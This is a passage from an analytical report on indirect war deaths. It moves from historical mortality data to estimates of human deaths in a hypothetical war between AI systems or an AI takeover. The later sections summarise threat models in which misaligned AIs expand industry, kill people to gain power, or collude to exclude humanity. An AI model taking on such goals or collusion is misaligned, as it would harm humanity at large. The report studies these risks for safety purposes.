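| Congo, 2006–07, baseline of 1.4 a month | 0.1 | 9.5 | 90 |
| Congo, 2006–07, baseline of 2.0 a month | 0.1 | 2.3 | 22 |
| Gaza, October 2023 to January 2025 | 27 | 3.1 | 0.11 |

(Spagat and colleagues give Gaza's violent death rate as 33.1 per 1,000 a year. That is almost the same as the share of people killed over the whole fifteen months, so the true annual rate seems to be nearer 27.)

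Indirect deaths were about three times as frequent in Congo as in Gaza using the IRC's baseline, but less frequent in Congo using the critics' baseline. Even with the critics' baseline, Congo's ratio of indirect to violent deaths is nearly 200 times higher than Gaza's. Most of the difference between the ratios comes from the rate of violent deaths, which in Gaza was more than 250 times Congo's.

When violent deaths are this rare, the source used to count them can also change the ratio greatly. The last IRC survey implies roughly 6,300 violent deaths a year in Congo. Incident reports gave about 9,300 battle deaths from 2004 to 2007, or some 2,300 a year. Using this lower number with the IRC's baseline raises the ratio from 90 to more than 240.

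Gaza's low ratio is just as poor a guide to how many bystanders died. Spagat and colleagues estimated that 22,800 children under 18 had died violently, more than twice the number of excess non-violent deaths at all ages. In the sample, more than half of the children who died violently were under 12, too young to have been fighters. Measuring the harm to bystanders by indirect deaths alone would leave out all the children who died violently.

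## What makes indirect deaths many or few

Congo and Gaza differed in how fast weapons killed people, but also in how long the fighting lasted, how healthy people were before the war and how much aid reached them. The table compares these conditions across the seven cases. A dagger (†) marks a figure or judgement that researchers dispute. Direct deaths include soldiers in every case except Bengal, and include only soldiers in the first two rows.

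| War and period counted | People exposed | Direct deaths | Indirect deaths | Indirect deaths per direct death | Main cause of indirect deaths | Were they intended? | Outside relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty Years' War, Germany (30 years) | 15 million | 250,000† | 2–5.75 million† | 8–23† | Plague, hunger | Mostly not | Little beyond alms |
| First World War, Germany (4 years) | About 65 million | 2.04 million | 424,000–763,000† | 0.2–0.4† | Hunger and related disease | Partly† | Little until 1919 |
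| Second World War, worldwide (6 years, 8 in China) | Much of Europe and Asia | 43–50 million† | 20–27 million† | 0.4–0.6† | Hunger and related disease | More than a third† | Rare, except in Greece |
| Bengal famine (2 years) | 60 million | Few, no firm count | 2.1 million† | In the thousands | Malaria, cholera, starvation | Mostly not† | Late and small |
| Iraq, 1991 (six-week war, then uprisings) | 18.4 million | 94,500† | 111,000† | 1.2† | Disease, probably from dirty water† | Apparently not† | Limited by sanctions |
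| Congo, 1998–2007 (nearly 9 years) | 60 million | 440,000† | 1.4–5 million† | 3–11† | Malaria, diarrhoea, chest infections | Mostly not | Patchy |
| Gaza, to January 2025 (15 months) | 2.2 million | 75,200 | 8,540 | 0.11 | Not established | Disputed† | Some aid, restricted |

The ratios are a poor guide to how deadly hunger and disease were. Iraq's ratio is three to six times Germany's, yet indirect deaths took about the same share of both populations, roughly 0.6 per cent in Iraq and 0.5 to 1 per cent in Germany. Germany's ratio is lower because two million of its soldiers died. Bengal has by far the highest ratio, but the Thirty Years' War killed a much larger share of the people exposed to it.

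### Health, relief and the fighting itself

*The Many Victims of War* attributed the differences between wars to three factors: people's health and health services before the war, the speed and extent of relief, and the intensity and duration of the fighting. Good health and quick relief reduce indirect deaths, which lowers the ratio of indirect to direct deaths. Intense fighting also lowers the ratio, but by adding direct deaths, so a war can have a low ratio even if no fewer people die of disease.

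The chapter's two extreme cases fit this account. Kosovo, where it found almost no indirect deaths in 1998–99, had fairly good basic services, and aid agencies quickly helped the people who fled. The fighting was short and intense. In Sierra Leone, where the chapter found 15.7 indirect deaths for each direct one, the war lasted almost 11 years. Fighters destroyed or looted clinics in most of the conflict zones, and some farmers couldn't plant their crops.

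Both numbers are uncertain, but Kosovo's is more reliable because the separate record of the dead also lists very few indirect deaths. Its compilers may have missed old people who died of untreated illness, but the ratio would reach 1 only if they had missed nearly 13,000 such deaths.

The count of 26,704 violent deaths in Sierra Leone is probably too low. The researchers took the trend from killings reported to the truth commission, then scaled it to match figures from the United Nations and Amnesty International. But the commission's total was only about 4,500, while around 5,000 people died in the capital in January 1999 alone, and Amnesty's figures covered only some months and districts. If twice as many people died violently, the ratio of indirect to violent deaths falls from 16 to about 8. If the lowest growth rate the researchers tried is also used, the ratio falls to about 1.

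Comparing Kosovo with Sierra Leone can't show which of the three factors matters most, because all three favoured Kosovo. Cases in which fewer things changed are more useful. Leningrad avoided major epidemics, but its people still starved. Athens escaped a second great famine once grain ships were arriving regularly, even though it was still under occupation. Both cases suggest that relief can matter more than a good health service.

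The chapter's list also leaves out how people got their food before the war, but dependence on bought grain probably explains why Mount Lebanon lost a far larger share of its people than Germany did under the same blockade.

The choice of whom to survey also affects the ratio. Darfur was poor and its people had little health care, yet its ratio of 2.3 was lower than Iraq's 3.3 for 1991. The chapter explained this partly by the fact that researchers in Darfur had studied the groups caught up in the conflict, among whom violent deaths were concentrated.

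### Studies across many countries

Jawad and colleagues compared each country only with itself, so permanent differences between countries, such as geography, cancel out. They also adjusted for changes in income, education, city living and weather. They defined a war as a conflict with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. In the year after, about 82 more civilians per 100,000 died than would have otherwise, with a 95 per cent interval from 14 to 149. They found no clear increase after smaller conflicts.

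Of the 29.4 million deaths the study attributed to war, 21.0 million were from infections, malnutrition and complications of pregnancy and birth. Another 6.0 million were from illnesses such as heart disease and diabetes, and 2.4 million were from injuries, mainly suicides and violence between individuals. Some of the violent deaths might have been direct war deaths, but leaving them out lowered the estimated increase in deaths only from 82 to 78 per 100,000 people.

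The total is less certain than its published interval of 22 to 37 million implies. If the true increase could be between 14 and 149 per 100,000, scaling the total in proportion gives a range of 5 to 54 million. An increase of 82 per 100,000 produces 29.4 million deaths only if about 1.3 billion people lived in countries at war in an average year. That number must include the whole populations of large countries where fighting affected only a few regions.

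The researchers checked their model against Iraq in 2004. The model estimated 20,902 indirect deaths, close to the yearly average of 16,181 from the household survey published in 2006. But a later, larger and more trustworthy survey implies nearly 78,000 a year.

In the same study, each additional battle death per 100,000 people was associated with 1.8 other deaths per 100,000 a year later, although the study's total implies a ratio of roughly 20 to 1.

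Comparing a country with itself at different times can't prove that war caused the deaths, since a collapsing government might cause both war and disease. The model could also understate war's effect because it holds income constant, and war kills some people by making them poorer.

*Armed conflict and child mortality in Africa* (Wagner, Heft-Neal and colleagues, 2018) matched 15,441 conflict events with 1.99 million births in 35 countries between 1995 and 2015. It compared babies born within 50 kilometres of fighting with babies born in the same region in peaceful periods. Fighting in the year of birth added 5.2 deaths per 1,000 births, an increase of 7.7 per cent. The study found higher risks up to 100 kilometres away and for eight years afterwards. Across the continent, it estimated 3.2 to 3.6 infant deaths for each direct death from conflict. Medical Xpress' *African armed conflict kills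 more children indirectly than in actual fighting* (2018) gives a total of 5 million deaths among children aged five and under.

Infants' risk of dying rose with the number of people killed in a nearby conflict, but less than proportionally. It rose by 3.0 per cent near conflicts that killed one to four people and by 26.7 per cent near those that killed more than 1,000. The larger conflicts killed at least 250 times as many people, but the added risk to infants was only about nine times as high. If similar numbers of infants lived near both kinds of conflict, there were far more indirect deaths per direct death in the smaller conflicts.

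This design gives better evidence of cause than a comparison of whole countries because it matches deaths to the time and place of the fighting. It can also find extra deaths that a falling national death rate would hide. But a local drought could still cause both fighting and infant deaths, and the records don't show what the babies died of. Wagner himself said that researchers still needed to study why children in conflict zones fared worse.

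Death records from Colombia suggest some causes of indirect deaths. *Excess Child Mortality Associated With Colombia’s Armed Conflict, 1998-2019* compares municipalities in years with and without conflict. Child mortality was 52 per cent higher where there was conflict. Deaths from diarrhoea and malnutrition were each about twice as common, and malaria deaths were more than five times as common, but deaths from injuries were no more common. Part of the difference in malaria may be due to where the armed groups operated, since remote lowlands can have both more mosquitoes and more fighters.

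Ghobarah, Huth and Russett (2003) compared countries in 1999 and found that the lingering effects of past civil wars took away about as many healthy years of life as the fighting under way that year. A survey that stops at the ceasefire would miss these later losses. However, comparing different countries in a single year can't easily separate the damage done by war from poor health that may have preceded it. Ghobarah and colleagues also held health spending constant, which Jawad and colleagues avoided because war can reduce that spending.

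### Sudan since 2023

Sudan's army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. Pre-war health, access to relief and the war's length all suggest that hunger and disease have killed a great many people. The health system was already fragile, and *Public health in Sudan* reports that only 14 per cent of hospitals were operating in March 2025. The New Indian Express' *A look at Sudan's brutal civil war by the numbers* reports that more than 19 million people faced acute hunger at the start of the war's fourth year. But these conditions don't guarantee a high ratio of indirect to direct deaths, because the violence has also been extreme.

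The best estimate of deaths from all causes covers only Khartoum State, which contains Sudan's capital. In *War-time mortality in Sudan*, Dahab, AbuKoura and colleagues (2025) collected names of the dead from two online surveys and from obituaries on social media. They used the overlap between these three lists to estimate how many deaths were on none of them. They calculated that 61,202 people had died in the state by June 2024, 26,024 of them from intentional injuries. The interval for the total is wide, from 22,000 to 209,000, because about 95 per cent of the estimated deaths were on no list.

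That works out at 9.7 deaths per 1,000 people a year, compared with a pre-war rate of 6.5 for Sudan as a whole. A baseline of 6.5 gives about 20,000 excess deaths, which is fewer than the violent deaths, so the ratio is negative, as in the Kosovo survey. Dahab and colleagues think Khartoum's pre-war rate was probably lower than the national one. A baseline of 5 would give about 3,600 indirect deaths and a ratio of 0.14.

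One would expect a low ratio in a city with intense fighting and better services than the rest of the country. But children under 15 made up no more than 5 per cent of the dead on any of the lists, a share Dahab and colleagues call implausibly low. About two-thirds of the population had also left, women and children more often than men, and Khartoum's total omits anyone who died of hunger or disease elsewhere. Countrywide, the share of reported deaths from causes other than injury rose slowly during the first 14 months, which one would expect as a war continues.

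Even the number of direct deaths in Sudan in 2025 is disputed. allAfrica's *Sudan's Death Toll in 2025 Could Be As High As 100,000* (2026) explains why one monitoring group, ACLED, counted about 19,000 while the Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted more than 70,000. ACLED includes only deaths it can link to a specific incident. Uppsala also accepts broad totals, such as the estimate of 60,000 people killed during and after the RSF's capture of El-Fasher, a city in Darfur. Nobody has counted the year's deaths from hunger and disease across the country. If they numbered 100,000, the ratio of indirect to direct deaths would be about 5 with ACLED's figure and 1.4 with Uppsala's.

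Sudan's sieges give stronger evidence about relief. The RSF surrounded El-Fasher for 18 months and built earth walls around it to starve the population, so deaths from hunger there were at least partly intended. According to TAG24's *Civilian death toll in Sudan war more than doubled in 2025*, a UN-backed assessment in November 2025 declared famine in El-Fasher and in Kadugli, a besieged city farther south. FEWS NET (2026), a famine-monitoring organisation, reported that food reached Kadugli and nearby Dilling after the sieges there broke early in 2026. It still expected many deaths, and it attributed its changed assessment partly to earlier deaths and the flight of residents, so new supplies do not explain all of the change.

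### From fighting to hunger and disease

The same causes of indirect death recurred in war after war, though seldom all at once. Armies took food, animals and farm workers, so farms produced less and civilians received a smaller share of it. Trade stopped because of blockades, export bans or a lack of transport, and people who bought their food went hungry even when farmers elsewhere had a surplus. Families fled, left their fields unsown and crowded into towns or camps where infections spread. Clinics, pumps and power stations failed when more people needed them. Food and medicine from outside make each of these easier to survive, so blocking relief makes them all deadlier.

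War can also lead to deaths in less obvious ways. Alda and Mc Evoy suggest that when war kills a family's earners, a daughter may marry young and die in childbirth, or a son may take a dangerous job and die in an accident. Few surveys would link either death to the war.

Losing food seems to have killed larger shares of people than losing services. Iraq lost most of its electricity in 1991, and indirect deaths that year probably came to no more than 0.6 per cent of its population. Famine killed about 3.5 per cent of Bengal's population, some 5 per cent of Java's and far more in Leningrad and Mount Lebanon. The comparison is not quite fair, because Iraq's engineers made fast repairs and its government handed out rations. Congo's experience also suggests that poor health services can keep causing deaths for years.

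The ratio of indirect to direct deaths varies from war to war because the two have different causes. Indirect deaths depend on food, crowding, services and relief, while direct deaths depend on whom the fighters attack and with what weapons. Either number can change a great deal while the other stays the same.

Estimates that multiply assumed rates can be badly wrong for the same reason. In Ethiopia's Tigray region, researchers at the University of Ghent combined projections for separate causes of death and estimated that war had killed 518,000 civilians. McGowan, Cassidy-Seyoum and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-attributable mortality in Tigray Region, Ethiopia*, criticised this method and instead surveyed Tigrayans living abroad. They estimated about 102,000 excess deaths among people aged 15 and over, with an interval from 17,000 to 159,000. Even if as many children under 15 died, the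 central estimate would be about 204,000, well under half the Ghent figure.

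## Arguments about human deaths in a war between AI systems

The estimates for Tigray concerned a real war, but no war between AI systems has happened. People who write about how many humans such a war would kill can therefore offer only arguments and personal estimates. Much of the debate took place in blog posts and their comments, and some of the writers warned that they had not thought about the question for long.

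### Why a secure AI might spare people when an AI at war would not

In a 2023 post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave three reasons why an AI that does not care at all whether people live would kill everyone. It could burn plants and animals for energy. It would eventually take the Sun's energy as well, and the Earth would freeze. And people who had built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might build another that could compete with it.

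In a comment replying to Soares, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guessed that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by only between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion, since it could eventually use matter and energy far beyond the Earth. Expanding industry as fast as possible would destroy the human habitat, but keeping the Earth livable would probably delay the AI by only about a month. Even a tiny preference for human survival would outweigh such small losses, and Christiano thought an AI could easily have one. He put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people closer to 50 per cent than to 99.

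Christiano argued that this calculation changes when an AI is at war with a peer, because the AI may need to develop fast or seize people's resources to win. Growing a few days faster can give one AI a much larger share of what all the AIs will eventually own, even though it adds almost nothing to the total. He called such conflict "the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover".

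Suppose two AIs start with equal industries that double every month. If one stops growing for a month to protect farms and water supplies, its rival ends up twice as large, and its own share of their combined industry falls from a half to a third. It might then lose the war and everything else it has. An AI with no rival would lose perhaps a billionth of its resources from the same delay.

The human deaths in this example would be unintended but foreseeable, like those in Persia when foreign armies took the country's grain and mules.

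Christiano thought two other causes of death were also more likely than plain indifference. Weak AIs might kill many people during a takeover, for example by carrying out threats. Some AIs might also have goals that conflict with human survival, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre. He gave no separate probability for deaths from a war between AIs and said he hadn't thought about the subject much.

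### How long the fighting would last

Soares answered that he did not particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources. He suspected that he and Christiano disagreed about how hard it would be for a single AI to gain an advantage decisive enough to end such fights quickly. Even people who expect very fast progress in AI disagree about this. One such person, in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, put the chance of several competing groups at no more than 80 per cent and could easily imagine a single AI in charge.

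If Soares is right, a quick victory would save nobody, because a winner indifferent to people would kill them afterwards. In a later interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, he said that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Christiano's view implies that a quick victory would help, because a secure winner would be able to spare people. The table combines the two arguments.

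| | The AIs care slightly about people | The AIs don't care at all |
|---|---|---|
| One AI wins quickly, or rivals make a lasting peace | People probably survive, because sparing them is cheap | People die as industry expands |
| Evenly matched AIs fight for a long time | People may die, because sparing them could mean defeat | People die as industry expands |

A war between AI systems makes a large difference to human survival only if the AIs would otherwise have spared people. If the AIs don't care about people at all, war mainly changes how soon people die.

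### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, gave estimates for many of these possibilities in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If misaligned AIs take over, he expects about 50 per cent of people to die and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 per cent. The 50 per cent is an average over outcomes ranging from almost no deaths to extinction. Neither figure is an estimate for a war between AIs.

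Greenblatt described the notes as "pretty low-effort" and the topic as very speculative. His definitions also differ from those used to count the dead in past wars. He counts people as dead if an AI, without their informed consent, alters their minds so much that they effectively become someone else. He defines extinction as a takeover causing the death of every human within 300 years.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other estimates |
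|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die; 30% of people die on average |
| Killing people to gain or keep power | 5%, if industry has not caused extinction | 25% of people die on average, on the same condition |
| AIs that want people dead | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| All causes | 25% | 50% of people die on average |

To estimate deaths from industry, Greenblatt started with an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. They might value people, or trade with others who do. He then guessed that a small motive would not be enough in about 20 per cent of such cases, and lowered this to 15 per cent because some AIs might care a great deal.

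He gave three reasons why a small motive might fail. An impatient AI might not accept even a month's delay, and an irrational one might never get round to protecting people. Third, several AIs might race to industrialise and be unable to coordinate. Every AI in the race might prefer that people live, but any AI that protected them alone might lose a substantial share of its resources. The AIs could all slow down together, but only if each trusted the others to do so. This is close to Christiano's argument, although it doesn't require the AIs to fight.

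Greenblatt did not give the race its own probability, but his other figures imply an upper limit. If the AIs have a small motive in 85 per cent of takeovers and it fails in 15 per cent of those, it fails in about 13 per cent of all takeovers. The race is only one of the three reasons it might fail, so it presumably accounts for less than that. In the other 15 per cent of takeovers, the AIs have no motive at all. Greenblatt therefore seems to give competition between AIs less weight than Christiano did.

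He did think that having many rogue AIs would make mass deaths during a takeover more likely, because one of them might have a use for a pandemic even if most did not.

The 85 per cent estimate affects the result most. One reader of the notes would put it at 10 to 15 per cent at most. If it were 15 per cent and the chance of failure stayed at 20 per cent, industry would kill a high fraction of people in nearly nine out of ten takeovers, compared with Greenblatt's one in four.

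In a forum discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, another reader objected that a billionth of the resources an AI could reach might still be a whole galaxy, so an AI that only slightly preferred a living Earth would take the galaxy instead. Greenblatt replied that he meant an AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources, however much that was. He argued that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His example is good evidence that minds can have such a preference, but weaker evidence that AIs will have it.

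An earlier comment under Soares's post, apparently also by Greenblatt, estimated a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people. He later lowered this to about 20 per cent. There are no past AI takeovers to base such estimates on, and the change shows how much they depend on judgement.

### Few deaths or nearly everyone

John Clark Levin, who has also written about deaths from AI, thinks a takeover that kills about half of humanity is unlikely. He expects either relatively few people or nearly everyone to die. He argues that people who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight back, and would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths low while they work, but deaths can rise suddenly when they fail. Levin compared this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while roughly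 half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

He also doubts that a rogue AI would be as rational as Greenblatt assumes when weighing how little it would lose by sparing people. He thinks current AI systems that defy people are usually behaving irrationally, and that more powerful ones may do the same.

Without assuming a takeover, Levin sees a 63 per cent chance that superintelligence kills less than 1 per cent of people and an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent. The remaining 29 per cent covers extinction and cases where a tiny number of people survive under the AI's total control. If a takeover happens, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die, and only this figure is comparable with Greenblatt's 50 per cent.

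Levin did not explain how he reached 89 per cent, but simple arithmetic reproduces it. If the 8 per cent and the 29 per cent together make up all the takeovers, and on average half of humanity dies in the first group and everyone dies in the second, then dividing 33 (half of 8, plus 29) by 37 gives 89 per cent. If this is what he did, he left out any takeover that killed less than 1 per cent of people. If such takeovers made up 10 of the remaining 63 percentage points, the figure would fall to about 70 per cent.

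His argument about resistance fits a war between AI and humanity better than a war between AIs. People who attacked an AI would no longer be bystanders, and the AI would have a reason to kill them. Two AIs fighting each other might do enormous damage without either trying to kill the survivors. Past wars have often killed a large minority of a population, as the Thirty Years' War did in Germany, though no army then had weapons that could kill everyone.

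### The case for bargaining

Rational AIs might never go to war, because war destroys things that both sides want. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein explains this with a model of war between states. He applies it to AIs and humans, but the same mathematics works for two AIs.

Suppose A and B both want a stock of resources worth 1. War destroys a share d, and the winner takes the rest. If A's chance of winning is p, then

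value of war to A = p × (1 − d)

value of war to B = (1 − p) × (1 − d)

The two sides' expected values from war add up to 1 − d, where d is the share of the stock that war would destroy. That is less than the whole stock, so some division of the stock leaves both sides better off than war. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20 per cent, each can expect 0.4 from fighting, so both do better under any deal that gives each more than 0.4.

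The model includes only the fighters' losses. Bystanders' deaths do not add to d unless one of the AIs cares about the bystanders or needs them. Two AIs could therefore consider their losses from a war small even if it killed billions of people.

AIs may also be better than governments at making deals. Jesse Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, suggests that an AI could let a rival inspect copies of it until the rival understood what the AI had committed to do. Two AIs could also jointly build a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty.

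Either AI might fear that an inspection would reveal a weakness. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, Anthony DiGiovanni and Clifton studied computer agents that can make revealing information conditional. For example, an AI could reveal its military strength, including a secret weapon, only if its rival had committed not to exploit that information. The two could then settle the dispute by a lottery in which each side's odds equal its chance of winning a war.

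### How bargaining can fail

A deal may be impossible if both sides are too confident. In the example above, if A and B each believed they had a 70 per cent chance of winning, each would expect 0.56 from war, and no division of the stock could give both that much. At 60 per cent, each would expect 0.48, so they could still agree. Goldstein argues that AI abilities are unusually hard to measure and that a new kind of war would have no track record. AIs that could inspect each other might overcome this, but each would need to know that the copy it inspected was genuine.

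A second danger is that one side expects to become weaker. Suppose A has an even chance of winning now but only a 20 per cent chance next year. War is worth 0.4 to A today and will be worth 0.16 then. B may promise A half of everything, but next year B could threaten war and force A to accept little more than 0.16. A might therefore attack now, even if both sides agree about the odds. Goldstein thinks AI makes this problem worse, because AI abilities can improve suddenly and AI systems may help improve themselves. The danger would be smaller if both AIs grew at the same rate.

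Two AIs that always keep their promises could still go to war. Each might commit in advance to refuse anything less than 60 per cent of what they are dividing, without knowing that the other had done the same. Clifton points out that a stronger ability to commit does not solve this problem and could make it worse. He suggests that AIs could agree beforehand on how to settle incompatible demands.

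Clifton thinks these failures are most plausible early on. AIs may be able to start a destructive war before they can build transparent successors or examine a rival's code. Even if they could do these things, the work might take so long that a rival would overtake them. An AI might also value harming its rival as an end in itself. Clifton considers pure spite unlikely, but he notes that training could encourage a milder form if it rewards an AI for beating its opponents rather than for doing well.

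The bargaining objection is therefore strongest for very capable AIs that have had time to study each other, and much weaker for the first AIs able to fight a war. Early AIs would probably need people to run power stations and build computers, so they would have a practical reason to keep many people alive. Christiano's warning concerns the period after a takeover, when AIs might need people less but also find it easier to make peace. None of these writers estimates how often bargaining would fail.

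### Limits on the fighting

If a war did start, the two sides might still limit it. Goldstein describes a game in which each side chooses between a limited war and an unlimited one. Each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side does best by matching the other's choice, so with these payoffs it should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

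Enemies who can't talk often rely on obvious stopping points such as a coastline, a border or a ban on poison gas. According to Goldstein, these usually work when both sides have something similar to protect. A government may spare enemy cities so that the enemy spares its own. AIs may have no cities or civilians, so humans would have nothing equivalent to threaten or spare in return. Some data centres are also in cities, where an attack on an AI's computers would kill the people nearby. Biological weapons might kill people without harming an AI.

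He suggests creating such stopping points deliberately, for instance by giving AIs their own territory or publishing a list that pairs each human city with a group of computers.

Goldstein writes about war between AIs and humans. Two AIs would resemble each other more closely than an AI resembles humans, and they might well agree to spare each other's data centres or power stations, which would incidentally protect some people. But if neither AI had people of its own to protect, they would have no similar reason to spare farms, clinics or cities. They would have such a reason if each relied on human workers or allies whom the other could harm.

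Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a war that escalates because machines enforce limits too rigidly. Governments give fleets of drones fixed rules about when to attack, and politicians tighten the rules to look tough. A small violation sets off an automatic response that crosses another limit, and the fighting spreads. The machines keep fighting until almost nobody is left.

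Human governments start this war, so it is not strictly a war between AI systems, although it could become one. Critch and Tsimerman classify the deaths as intentional because, at the outset, someone meant to kill at least some people. If each death were classified separately, as in the two-by-two table of cause and intent, many would be unintended.

### Peace that leaves people out

Some people have hoped that humans could play rival AIs off against each other. *AI risk model* (2016), a post on Kaj Sotala's website, said it was far from obvious that this would work. Two commenters on Soares's post raised similar doubts. One said that several AIs could divide the universe among themselves and leave humanity out of the negotiations. The other compared AIs to colonial powers, which fought one another constantly while they conquered other peoples. A third commenter replied that AIs might find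 it no easier to coordinate with each other than with humans.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also warns that it would be rational for two AIs to work together at humans' expense if that made their goals easier to achieve. Fast communication and the ability to examine each other's workings might make such cooperation easier for AIs than for people, so the same abilities that help AIs avoid war could also help them exclude humans.

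Research on conflict between AIs can miss this danger because of how it defines conflict. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines conflict as any outcome that could be made better for one agent without being made worse for another. If only the AIs count as agents, a deal that satisfied them both but starved everyone else would not be a conflict. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) criticises a similar omission in work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It argues that aligning an AI with a single user's wishes ignores the harm the AI may do to third parties. The paper is about regulating AI agents, not war, but its criticism also applies to an AI that fights loyally for its owner.

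Critch and Tsimerman also describe a scenario in which people starve without any war or secret agreement. Robots gain legal rights, take over most jobs and become the main buyers of goods. Covering farmland with solar panels then becomes more profitable than growing food, and pollution that is harmless to machines rises in some regions. People protest, but they have lost their economic and political power. The machines kill the violent protesters, and most of the remaining people die of starvation or other side effects within a few years after the world gives up farming.

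Critch and Tsimerman describe this as a possible future but don't estimate how likely it is. It would happen only if neither the robots nor the few people who still own machines paid to keep enough farms running, although feeding everyone would probably cost very little in such a rich economy. If Greenblatt is right that AIs will probably have at least a small motive to keep people alive, this kind of starvation is unlikely unless competition makes even a small expense unaffordable.

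## Which parts of the historical pattern carry over to AI systems

The published estimates of deaths from an AI takeover don't include a figure for a war between AI systems. We can't get one from the ratio of indirect to direct deaths, because that requires a count of people killed by weapons, and AI systems at war might target only each other's computers, robots and power lines. If weapons kill nobody, the four-to-one ratio gives zero indirect deaths. If stray missiles kill 1,000 people, it gives 4,000, whether the power stays on or fails for two billion people.

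The ratio of indirect to direct deaths in a particular past war can't reliably predict the deaths in a war between AI systems. For the same 1,000 direct deaths, Gaza's ratio of 0.11 gives 110 indirect deaths, Congo's ratio of 11 gives 11,000, and a Bengal ratio of 4,200 gives 4.2 million. Nobody could know in advance which to use, because the ratio depends heavily on how many people the fighters shoot, and that is what would change most if machines replaced soldiers. Counting destroyed machines as direct deaths would not solve this, because nobody has measured how many people go hungry for each server or drone lost, and an AI system that runs as thousands of copies has no obvious unit to count.

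### People exposed, death rate and time

For Bengal, the share of the population that died was a better measure than any ratio. The same idea works for a war in which weapons kill few people:

Indirect deaths = people exposed × excess death rate × time

The people exposed are those who lose food, clean water, power or medical care because of the war. The excess death rate here is the number of extra non-violent deaths per person per year, so anyone using the formula must estimate the peacetime rate of such deaths and add deaths from stray weapons separately.

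Spagat and colleagues estimate that excess non-violent deaths in Gaza came to about 0.4 per cent of the population in 15 months. The same share of the world's 8.2 billion people is about 31 million. Famine killed about 3.5 per cent of Bengal's people in two years, which would be 287 million people worldwide. These numbers illustrate the arithmetic and are not forecasts.

The count of deaths in Bengal's famine also covers a longer period than the count for Gaza. The next table compares several wars by applying each one's yearly death rate to the world's population for a single year.

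| Rate borrowed from | Indirect deaths per 1,000 people a year | Deaths in one year among 8.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, First World War | 1.6–2.9 | 13–24 million |
| Iraq, 1991 | up to 6.0 | up to 49 million |
| Congo, 2006–07 | 2.3–9.5 | 19–78 million |
| Gaza, to January 2025 | 3.1 | 25 million |
| Bengal, 1943–44 | 17.5 | 144 million |

Even this range leaves out the worst cases. Mount Lebanon lost between a quarter and a half of its people in about three years, and the same share of the world's population would be 2 to 4 billion people.

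Applying a local death rate to the whole world can greatly overstate the number of deaths. Researchers studied Gaza and Bengal because war had hit them unusually hard, and most places in most wars suffer less. Bengal's famine did not spread to all of India. If a war between AI systems exposed a tenth of the world's population to conditions like Bengal's for two years, 29 million people would die, compared with 287 million if everyone were exposed.

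It can also give far too low a number, because these disasters happened while most of the world was still working. Gaza received food and medicine from outside, and its survey ended before the famine of August 2025. Its people were also young. People over 64 made up 2 per cent of those surveyed but 26 of the 59 who died of illness or other natural causes. That age group is a much larger share of the world's population, so losing hospitals and medicines would probably kill a larger proportion of people worldwide than it did in Gaza.

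Scaling Gaza's deaths to the world's population multiplies them by about 3,700, and multiplies any error in them by the same amount. The survey's interval of 4,540 to 12,500 deaths becomes 17 to 46 million. Spagat and colleagues warn that the interval covers only sampling error, not systematic biases or errors in the baseline.

The formula's three terms also affect one another, which a single average rate hides. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the world's food reserves would last four to seven months. A war that stopped farming for three months might therefore cause little starvation, while one that stopped it for two years could kill far more than eight times as many people.

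### Whether the fighters need people

Rulers at war have usually needed people to grow food, work in factories, fight and pay taxes, so they have had a reason to keep at least some civilians alive. Commanders in the Thirty Years' War wanted peasants to stay on the land. In 1943 officials in Bengal fed Calcutta's war workers first.

People whose work a belligerent did not want had much less protection. Germany's Hunger Plan intended for people in Soviet cities to starve, and German hospitals let psychiatric patients starve. These were deliberate policies of a murderous government, so they are poor evidence of what an indifferent one would do. But they show that a state can keep its factories running while letting people starve if it has no use for them.

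AI systems would depend on human workers until they could run mines, power stations and chip factories with robots, after which they might not need people at all. Redwood Research's notes on takeover suggest that killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies for a transitional period. But such protection might cover only people who are useful to the AI systems, just as it did not extend to landless labourers in Bengal.

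If AI systems didn't need people, they would also have one less reason to kill them. The Allies blockaded Germany because a hungry population weakens an army, and bombers attacked cities partly because munitions workers lived there. Starving people would not weaken an AI that had no human workforce, so deaths like those from the blockade would be less likely, unless one of the AIs cared about people and the other used them as hostages.

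Competition for resources could still produce something like the Hunger Plan. An AI that took all of a city's electricity would leave residents with none, even if it did not aim to kill anyone.

### Relief from outside

In many past wars, people survived because people outside the fighting sent food. Swedish ships carried Canadian wheat to Greece, and aid agencies quickly reached refugees from Kosovo. A war that wrecked farms and ports on every continent would leave no outsiders with food to spare.

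However, a war between AI systems need not be fought everywhere. If the damage stayed close to data centres and chip factories, farmers elsewhere could keep exporting food for as long as ports, ships and payment systems worked. The relief of Greece also depended on enemies agreeing to let the ships through. Two AI systems could make a similar agreement if one wanted people to live and the other didn't object.

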